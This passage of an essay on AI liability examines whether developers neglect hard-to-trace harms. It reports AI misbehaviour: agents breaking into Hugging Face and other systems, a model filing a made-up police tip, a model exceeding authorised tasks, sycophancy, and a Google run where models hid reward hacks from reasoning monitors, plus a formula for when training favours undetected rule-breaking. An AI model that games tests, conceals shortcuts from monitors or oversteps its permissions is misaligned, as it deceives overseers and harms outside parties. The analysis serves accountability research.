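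OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for young users. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' examples may all predate it. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

California sued on 16 November over a failure that was much easier to trace. In July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. They all belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to divide the blame among several companies.

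The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The state is using OpenAI's knowledge of its own models against it, much as Wagner predicted for chemical companies that test their products. It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and of withholding details of other incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of 80 known incidents of "loss of control", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), but press coverage does not explain what he counted. If the state is right that OpenAI is withholding information, outsiders may be unable to trace even a break-in when only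 the company holds the logs.

California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, and is asking for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In announcing the suit, the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Although the attack was not diffuse, that cost is, since thousands of companies may spend more on security after such a break-in and few of them could recover the money from OpenAI.

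### What safety frameworks cover

The best evidence that developers prioritize sudden disasters over slow harms is their own safety plans. These plans, called *frontier safety frameworks*, list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will need if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these plans remain voluntary.

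In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

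The assistant in the fraud example, which has ten million users and causes $300 million in losses, would fall far below that threshold. With a billion users it would cause $30 billion in losses, still too little to count as severe. Severity alone can therefore explain why such a framework leaves out this harm, even if nobody writing it thought about lawsuits.

The other conditions are more open to the charge of neglect. A developer cannot measure a harm it never studies, so requiring a danger to be measurable can turn a lack of research into a reason not to track the danger. The condition about speed has a sensible basis, because a company has to prepare for a sudden harm in advance but can correct a slow one after noticing it, provided somebody is watching for it.

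Lawsuits over sudden disasters are not always easy to win either. If a terrorist learns part of a method from a chatbot, part from textbooks and part from a friend, the victims may find it very hard to prove that the chatbot made the difference. Developers still track the risk of biological weapons, which suggests that their frameworks prioritize risks more by the size and speed of the disaster than by the chance that someone could trace it to the company.

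Unlike OpenAI, which stopped tracking persuasion, Google tests for manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cyberattacks, automated AI research, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with 12 to those weapons and seven to cyberattacks. Google and OpenAI are both American companies and face much the same liability law, so the law alone cannot explain why they treat persuasion differently.

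Google's tests still do not cover most of the lower half of the table. The report classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate other people. An assistant that slightly weakens its users' judgement without anyone intending it doesn't fit that category. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. This may only mean that the model did not reach Google's threshold for manipulation and so needed no special safeguards.

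A company's spending on safeguards depends partly on which risks it tracks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had already linked new monitoring and security measures to Astra and the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring has an overhead of about 20 per cent in computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A slow harm outside the framework has no threshold that would trigger spending on that scale.

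This pattern fits neglect of diffuse harm better than steering toward it. OpenAI spent heavily after one traceable failure, but that does not show that it moved to designs with more diffuse harm. The same summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The report fits the steering claim poorly because the team assessed catastrophic risks, and a company that cared only about traceable harm would be more likely to cut the staff who study slow harms.

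### Harms that OpenAI acted on

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version praised users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Users had liked the update in trials. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

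The flattery looks like a by-product of training on users' approval. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a developer that trains on their approval will get flattery regardless of the law. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update also counts against the idea that developers ignore harms for which few people can sue. But users had noticed the flattery at once and posted examples online, so OpenAI's reputation was at stake. An update that made the model agree with bad plans 2 per cent more often would not have embarrassed OpenAI, and without a test for flattery the company would probably have missed the change.

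Six months later OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of its users (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's decision to measure and publish these rates is evidence that it was not determined to avoid knowing about such cases.

The figures would be of limited use to a claimant, though, because they include no comparison group. If 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal planning, ChatGPT might have caused none of those cases or 100 of them, and it might have prevented others. A traceable harm may also have prompted the research, since the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued OpenAI over his suicide two months earlier.

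In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

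Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a loss to avoid harm before anyone sues. It is weaker evidence about diffuse harm, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can cause another Hugging Face attack, which victims could trace to OpenAI within days. The flattery update is better evidence about diffuse harm, because OpenAI gave up something its users liked to stop a harm that would mostly have been untraceable.

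### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Training can make an AI system's failures harder to detect even if nobody at the company wants that, as happened in a training run at Google.

Developers often improve a model by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut, called a *reward hack*, that earns a high score without doing the task. For example, it might alter the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention the shortcut there.

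In the Google run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's technical report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning during training. But features of the answers that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

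If those features reflect the number of shortcuts fairly well, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs.

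Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a task honestly 80 per cent of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning 18 per cent of the time, and takes a shortcut silently 2 per cent of the time. Honest attempts score 0.5 on average because the task is hard. Shortcuts score 1, but a penalty reduces the score to 0.4 if the model mentions the shortcut. In each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its score.

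| | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 80% | 76% | 53% |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 2% | 15% | 43% |
| All shortcuts | 20% | 24% | 47% |

The developer added the penalty to reduce shortcuts. By chance, a few attempts were silent about their shortcuts and kept their full score, so training favored silence without the model needing a plan to hide anything. Lawsuits have a similar unintended effect when they remove products with traceable harms and leave the others on sale.

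Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the same thing can happen with safety rules when a monitor catches only some violations. Let *G* be the extra reward from breaking a rule, *P* the penalty and *d* the chance that the monitor notices. Training favours breaking the rule if

**G > d × P**

If breaking the rule adds 3 points, the penalty is 20 and the monitor notices one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 2 points, so breaking the rule still raises the expected score. If the monitor noticed one in five, the expected penalty would be 4 points, and breaking the rule would lower the expected score. But further training can lower the detection rate, *d*, again, because violations the monitor misses score best. Baum therefore expects better monitors to help but not to solve the problem.

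The same inequality applies when a company that cares only about money chooses a design, with *G* as the extra profit, *P* as the damages and *d* as the chance that a victim can prove her case. But managers can see what they are choosing, unlike a training process, which reinforces whatever scored well.

Selection in training can also produce diffuse harm directly. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent and penalises it for every complaint. Customers complain about large refund errors but rarely notice when a refund is 50 cents short. Training may then reinforce small underpayments, which could add up to millions of dollars even though no one asked for them.

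Developers could discover such patterns by measuring outcomes directly, as Google did when it examined the model's answers separately from its reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works for large models, developers will have less excuse for not knowing why their products fail in ways that nobody notices.

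### Cheating by vague instruction

Managers can also benefit from harm without ordering it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested how people behave when a machine cheats for them. Participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

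Other participants had a machine report for them. About three-quarters stayed honest when they had to give it explicit rules for what to report, but no more than about one in six did when they only had to choose a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, where choosing profit let them gain from a lie without spelling it out.

A manager who tells a team of AI agents to increase subscriptions, without saying how, is in a similar position. If the agents find that making users dependent works best, the company's files will contain no instruction to do so. The experiment is therefore another reason to be cautious when a company's records show no intention to harm. It is less informative about liability, because the participants were individuals playing for small sums and no victim was going to sue them. They seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. The experiment did not test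 whether AI developers give vague instructions for the same reason, and in a company, lawyers and colleagues may also object.

### Design choices that make tracing harder

Some common features of AI products make harm harder to trace, but companies have ordinary reasons for all of them.

How long a developer keeps conversations affects which injuries anyone can prove. If it deletes them after 30 days, a family that sues over a suicide may still be able to save the transcript, but a man who loses his savings a year after an assistant recommended an investment will have no record unless he kept his own. Developers ordinarily delete conversations for privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and deleted text can't be stolen. If a company keeps the text to train new models, privacy can explain why it removes users' names, but not why it would remove the record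 of which model version wrote each answer. Removing that record could therefore suggest a wish to avoid evidence.

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it. The developer then sees none of the conversations, other companies can modify the model, and a victim may never learn which model she used. But businesses like open weights because they can keep their data private, and researchers like them because they can study the model closely. Open weights also make it easier to investigate general causation, which is whether a model can cause a given kind of harm. Researchers can put the same questions to an unchanging copy thousands of times, whereas the developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it. A company that wanted to hide its harms would have reasons both for and against publishing the weights.

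In a chain of agents, systems from different companies pass work to one another. Suppose a shopping agent finds a supplier, a second company's agent prepares the invoice, and a third company's agent pays $5,000 into a fraudster's account. Each company logs only its own agent's messages, so none has a record of the whole sequence. If the evidence leaves all three equally likely to have made the error, none of them pays damages, as with the two parties in Shavell's example. But a retailer has good reason to buy a payment system instead of building one, apart from any effect on liability.

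A company can also require a human to approve the AI system's recommendations, most obviously to catch mistakes. But approval also gives the victim someone else to blame, and it can make an AI error look like an ordinary human one. Doctors misdiagnose patients without AI too, so a patient may not be able to tell whether the model misled her doctor or the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

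De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use a mathematical model to study who should be liable in such cases. If the professional is liable, she has good reason to check the AI's answers. If the developer is liable, she may use the AI partly to shift the blame, and may check less. But the developer invests in accuracy only if it expects to pay for errors. They conclude that making the professional liable can be worthwhile only if it leads her to check, and that developer liability becomes more attractive once the AI is accurate enough to need little checking.

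They also find that a more accurate system can do more harm. Suppose an error costs a patient $10,000, and the doctor expects to bear $8,000 of that through damages and lost reputation. Checking costs her $200 and catches every error. If the AI system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, checking saves her $240 on average, so she checks. If the error rate falls to 2.2 per cent, checking saves her only $176, so she stops. Errors then harm 22 in every 1,000 patients, up from none. This costs an average of $220 per patient, more than the $200 check. A developer could truthfully advertise the system as more accurate even though it injured more people.

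When no professional is involved, a disclaimer can put the user in the same position. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that OpenAI's notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" shifts the work of checking to users, although the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it. Maitra et al. accept that some users, such as lawyers, have a duty to check. The warning is true, and leaving it out would be worse. Its effect on traceability depends on whether a court treats an injured user's failure to check as the cause of her loss.

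### The missing test

No known study tests whether AI developers choose designs because their harms are harder to trace. De Chiara and colleagues offer theory but no data, and the episodes at OpenAI and Google each have at least one simpler explanation.

Akey and Appel's study of toxic waste suggests a way to test whether developers steer toward harm that is hard to trace. In some American states, families have begun to win or settle chatbot cases. Researchers could compare developers with many users in those states to developers whose users live mostly elsewhere. If developers are steering, the first group's new models should cause more diffuse harm once the penalties rise, while mere neglect would leave it about the same.

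Such a study would be difficult because there are few large developers, they replace their models every few months, and most sell the same product everywhere. It would also need a measure of diffuse harm for each model. OpenAI's mental health figures show that a developer can count rare problems among hundreds of millions of users, but those figures lack a comparison group, which researchers would need.

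## Whether provenance records would change the incentive

The DES daughters lost most of their early cases because nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. A reliable record of the manufacturer for each prescription would have solved that problem. The equivalent for AI is a *provenance record*, which is a log, label or identifier that ties an output or action to the system and company it came from. AI developers could keep such records more easily than a clinic in 1953, because their products run on computers that already log much of what they do. But the records would help some victims far more than others, and the company that might have to pay damages usually decides whether to keep them.

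### What each kind of record ties together

A *signed content label* is attached to the file it describes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. When an image generator makes a picture, it attaches a statement of what made the picture and when. It also computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate and recompute the hash to see whether the picture has changed.

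The label is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many websites delete it when people upload a file. Most genuine photographs carry no label either, so a missing label doesn't show whether a picture is genuine.

A *watermark* is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In one method for text, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves, differently at each step, and the generator slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Suppose favoured words make up 70 per cent of a watermarked text and 50 per cent of any other. A watermarked text of 200 words then has about 140 favoured words, a count that an ordinary text of that length would reach by chance less than once in ten million times. A watermarked message of 30 words has about 21, and about 2 per cent of ordinary messages of that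 length would score as high. Translating a text or asking another model to reword it usually destroys the watermark, and people who run a model from published weights can skip the watermarking step.

An *agent identifier* works like a number plate. When an AI agent visits a website or sends a message to another company, it signs the request with a key that its operator has registered. The recipient can then record who operates the agent and whom to contact about it. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser, or logs in with its user's password, may leave no identifier.

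An *interaction log* stores what the user typed, what the system answered, which outside tools it used, and when. The transcript in the suicide case is an example. The developer may delete a log after a month, and has no log if people run the model on their own computers.

A *version record* shows which model produced an answer, and which hidden instructions and safety filters were in force. Developers often change all of these without changing the product's name. If the developer has also kept the old model, a family's experts could run the same conversation 1,000 times on both it and its replacement. If the old model encouraged suicide in 40 runs and the new one did so in two, the family would have evidence of a fault that the developer knew how to fix. The experts can't run this test if the developer has deleted the old model.

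| Record | What it connects | Obstacle to tracing that it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Signed content label | A file to the company that signed it | Many possible makers |
| Watermark | A text or picture to the developer that holds the key | Many possible makers, even after someone removes the label |
| Agent identifier | An action to the agent's operator | Several companies in one chain |
| Interaction log | A person to particular answers on particular dates | Delay and forgotten exposure |
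| Version record | An answer to a particular design | Products that change before anyone can study them |

The records are more useful when combined. In the earlier example, three companies' agents found a supplier, prepared an invoice and paid $5,000 to a fraudster. If each agent signed its messages and included a shared transaction number, an investigator could combine the three logs and see where the fraudster's account first appeared. Being equally likely to have made the error would no longer protect the companies from liability.

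### What a complete record leaves unproved

No provenance record changes the background rate of an injury. Suppose several companies sell similar products, and a victim used one of them but does not know which. If a company has a share *s* of all users, the chance that its product caused her injury is

**s × (RR − 1) / RR**

A provenance record replaces *s* with 1 for the company whose product she used and with 0 for the others, but doesn't change the relative risk, RR. For a company with a tenth of the market, the record makes the following difference.

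| Injury | Relative risk | Probability of causation without a record | With a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature disease, such as the DES daughters' cancer | Very high | About 10% | Nearly 100% |
| An injury that the product makes three times as common | 3 | 7% | 67% |
| Fraud losses among the assistant's users | 1.05 | 0.5% | 5% |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the record turns the first two cases from losses into probable wins. The fraud victim still loses, even if she can prove every word the assistant wrote to her. Injured users would also lose if an assistant raised the number of people with some injury from 10 in every 1,000 users to 11. With perfect logs, a court could identify all 11 people and every answer they received, but not which of them would otherwise have been unharmed.

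Logs can sometimes divide the victims into groups with stronger and weaker claims. Suppose 100,000 of the assistant's ten million users asked it about the fraudulent offer, and it told them the offer was genuine. Without the assistant, 20,000 of them would have lost money, but 80,000 did. The relative risk in this group is 4, so the probability of causation is 75 per cent and each victim has a good case. The group accounts for 60,000 of the 100,000 extra losses. The other 40,000 are spread among about two million victims, whose probability of causation falls to 2 per cent. In this example, the logs make more than half of a diffuse harm attributable. They would not do so if the assistant had slightly weakened everyone's judgement over several months and never mentioned the offer.

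Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this kind of uncertainty to that in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have cured the patient, and argues that injury law needs adjusting rather than replacing. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery, which is a form of proportional liability. But a court needs a figure for that chance, and a log of what the doctor or the AI system did can't provide one.

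### Tesla's missing crash data

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car crash, an ordinary attributable harm. The car had recorded the crash in detail, but the victims still spent years trying to get the record.

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away from the road to pick up his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically sent Tesla a file showing what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

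Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the file. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on its servers, although the company later said in court that it had always had the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker they hired, known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas, found the file within minutes.

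The file showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and still planned a path through Angulo's parked truck. At trial, the plaintiffs used it to argue that the system should have warned the driver that the road was ending, and Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

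Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file deliberately, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. Having to pay those costs would not, on its own, give a company much reason to look hard for a record that might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

The jury may have imposed a larger penalty for hiding data. In discussing the punitive damages, Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions that Tesla had deleted data, and a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict. Two experts on vehicle data interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead stressed that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and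 monitored their attention poorly. The jury did not explain its reasons, so the verdict is uncertain evidence that hiding a record is expensive.

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a second copy outside Tesla's control. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract the file from a car that crashed today. Tesla may have had security reasons for this, but the change leaves victims more dependent on the company. Users of a chatbot depend on its developer even more, because the developer runs the system on its own computers and the police have no equivalent of a crashed car to keep as evidence.

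### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up witness statement to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had been testing the model by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions forbade it to submit anything destructive but did not rule out filling in forms. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

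The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip. The police had the message, which their website had marked as spam, and Anthropic had a transcript of the test. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September. By then 72 days had passed, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

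The police could have learned at once from an agent identifier that the tip came from an AI system run by Anthropic. A watermark would have been less useful because the message was only about 30 words long, and a police force that tested every short tip would wrongly flag some from real witnesses.

Anthropic's other investigations show how easily a company can overlook something in its own logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems. The search found three but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while gathering files for the outside evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review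 those. The company reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious, and it discovered the false tip 19 days later.

The two results are consistent, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins. But a search for break-ins may miss false statements to the police, and a search for false statements will miss a small rise in fraud.

The episode is also evidence against the objection that companies hide any record that could embarrass them. The tip was in a spam folder and nobody outside Anthropic suspected anything, yet the company told the police and published an account. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal", so the company was not admitting to an injury that could cost it millions in damages.

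### Making a missing record count against the company

A company might not keep records that mainly help people sue it. In the earlier example, poor records cut the damages for Design A from $90 million to $40 million, because only four of its ten victims could still prove their cases.

Companies also need logs to find faults, and a log can clear a company of blame, for instance if it shows that the chatbot repeatedly urged the man to call a crisis line. The objection is therefore strongest against keeping detailed logs after engineers have finished with them but before victims have sued.

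The law can reply by presuming the worst when a record is missing, as the Acid Rain Program does when a power plant's instruments fail. If courts presumed that Design A caused the injuries of the six people who lack proof, poor records would cost the company $100 million instead of saving it money. But the presumption has to be reliable. If *q* is the chance that a court applies it to each of those six, the company with poor records expects to pay, in millions of dollars,

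**40 + 60q**

That exceeds $90 million only if *q* is greater than five-sixths. If courts applied the presumption half the time, the company would expect to pay $70 million and would still be better off with poor records.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) adopts part of this approach. It covers products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. She still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but in certain situations the court must presume part of this. The company may rebut each presumption.

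| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
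| Proof is excessively difficult because the matter is so complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

In the suicide case, the family could ask for the transcripts and the version record. If the developer refused, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. The family would then have to show that suicide is a typical result of such a defect, or prove in some other way that the chatbot caused the death.

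The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. A court can make the company compile information from its files, but the company cannot disclose a log that it never kept or that it deleted before anyone complained. The directive therefore more clearly penalises a company for hiding a record than for not making one.

It also does not help the fraud victims, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Even if it did cover such losses, a claimant relying on the presumption for complex cases would have to show that a causal link was likely, and a 5 per cent chance would not meet that standard.

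The EU's AI Act could partly make up for missing logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. A supplier that built a system without logging would violate this requirement, so a court might presume that the system was defective. The supplier could reply that logging is meant to document injuries, not prevent them.

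These duties are not yet in force. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they mainly bought time. So for nearly a year, victims in Europe will be able to demand records that AI companies do not yet have to create.

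The logging duties will also miss many relevant products. The European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, lists scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses. A general chatbot is not high-risk unless a company uses it for such a purpose. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when harm can emerge years later. The product directive lets some people whose injuries were slow to appear claim up to 25 years after the product went on the market, when the logs may be long gone. DES manufacturers had to keep their records for five years, which was also too short.

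The Act's rule on marking content took effect sooner. Developers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, and since 2 December 2026 the rule has also covered certain systems that were on the market before August. These marks help show that content came from an AI system, but the rule does not require them to identify the user, the conversation or the model version.

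The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims that a company had been careless, would have gone further. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, presents it as a response to the difficulty of suing over opaque algorithms. Courts could have ordered companies to preserve and disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed carelessness if a company disobeyed. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the carelessness affected the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

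The withdrawal removed a useful penalty for destroying evidence but made little difference in cases of diffuse harm. Even without the withdrawal, a claimant would have had to prove that the system's output caused her loss, which the fraud victims cannot do.

### What the records cost in privacy

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and feared that evidence was disappearing. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order violated the privacy of users who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already saved. The court later ordered it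 to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

A developer therefore cannot promise that only an injured user will see a log. The publishers wanted the chats as evidence about newspaper articles, but the same files included people's questions about illness, debt and marriage. Some people may stop asking such questions if they expect strangers to read them. If they then get worse help or none, that harm is also diffuse, and it will not appear in any log because they never asked the questions.

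A developer could keep much less and still help victims prove their cases. After each conversation, it could sign the transcript together with the version number, give the user the signed copy, and keep only the hash rather than the text. If the man's family later produced his copy, anyone could check that nobody had altered it. The victim would also have a copy that the developer could not delete, which the Tesla plaintiffs obtained only by luck. Signed copies would do little for people who lose them, or for outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who never used the model.

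The text of conversations is most useful for proving attributable harm. To find out whether one version of an assistant raised fraud losses, researchers mainly need to know who used it, for how long, and whether they lost money. Combining usage records with bank records also creates privacy risks, but nobody has to read the conversations. A legislator worried about diffuse harm could therefore let developers delete the text early but require them to keep the version record and dates of use much longer.

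### Whether better records would move the harm

Provenance records raise what a company pays for attributable harm but not what it pays for most diffuse harm. This could backfire if companies steer toward the harm that costs them less. In the earlier example, the company chose Design A only while its records were poor. With good records, it would return to Design B, whose harm is diffuse and three times as large. A presumption that makes the company keep good records does not prevent this, because no victim of Design B can win a case even with those records.

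A developer can switch to a design whose harm is harder to attribute only if such a design exists. No obvious redesign would turn false police tips or break-ins into a slight rise in some common injury, so a developer that fears being identified will probably just try to stop them. Developers have more choice with medical advice. If complete logs let patients prove every wrong answer a chatbot gave them, the developer could train it to avoid definite answers and always recommend seeing a doctor. Lawyers would then find no dangerous sentence to quote, but some users with early symptoms of cancer might wait longer to get help than they would have after a direct answer. Most people who are diagnosed late never asked a chatbot anything, so no patient could show that the vague answer had caused her delay.

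Training could produce a similar shift without anyone choosing it. In Google's accidental experiment, penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning led the model to mention fewer shortcuts but take more. Likewise, if a developer trains its models to avoid the failures it finds in its logs, it may be left with failures that the logs don't record.

There is no known case of a developer shifting to more diffuse harm because its records improved, and the European rules are too new to have produced one. Detecting such a shift would require information about what happened to users afterwards. For example, if a patient consults a chatbot, her later diagnosis is in a hospital's files and not in the chatbot's log, which ends when she closes the conversation.

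## Whether audits can find harm that no single case shows

To find out whether an AI product has raised the rate of an injury, someone has to compare how often the injury occurs among users and among similar people who did not use the product. An *audit* is an examination of a system or its effects by someone other than the team that built it. Many AI auditors examine only the system, for instance by trying to provoke dangerous answers, but they would have to follow its users to detect a small rise in a common injury.

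### Withholding a feature from some users

Suppose a developer gives its assistant a long-term memory, and an auditor wants to know whether this makes users more likely to develop an anxiety disorder. The developer withholds the feature from a randomly chosen group of users, known as a *holdout group*, and after two years the auditor compares their diagnoses with those of users who got it. Since only chance decided who got the feature, any difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the feature. Comparing users who turn the memory off with users who leave it on could mislead her, because anxious people may be more likely to turn it off.

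The number of people she needs in each group is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

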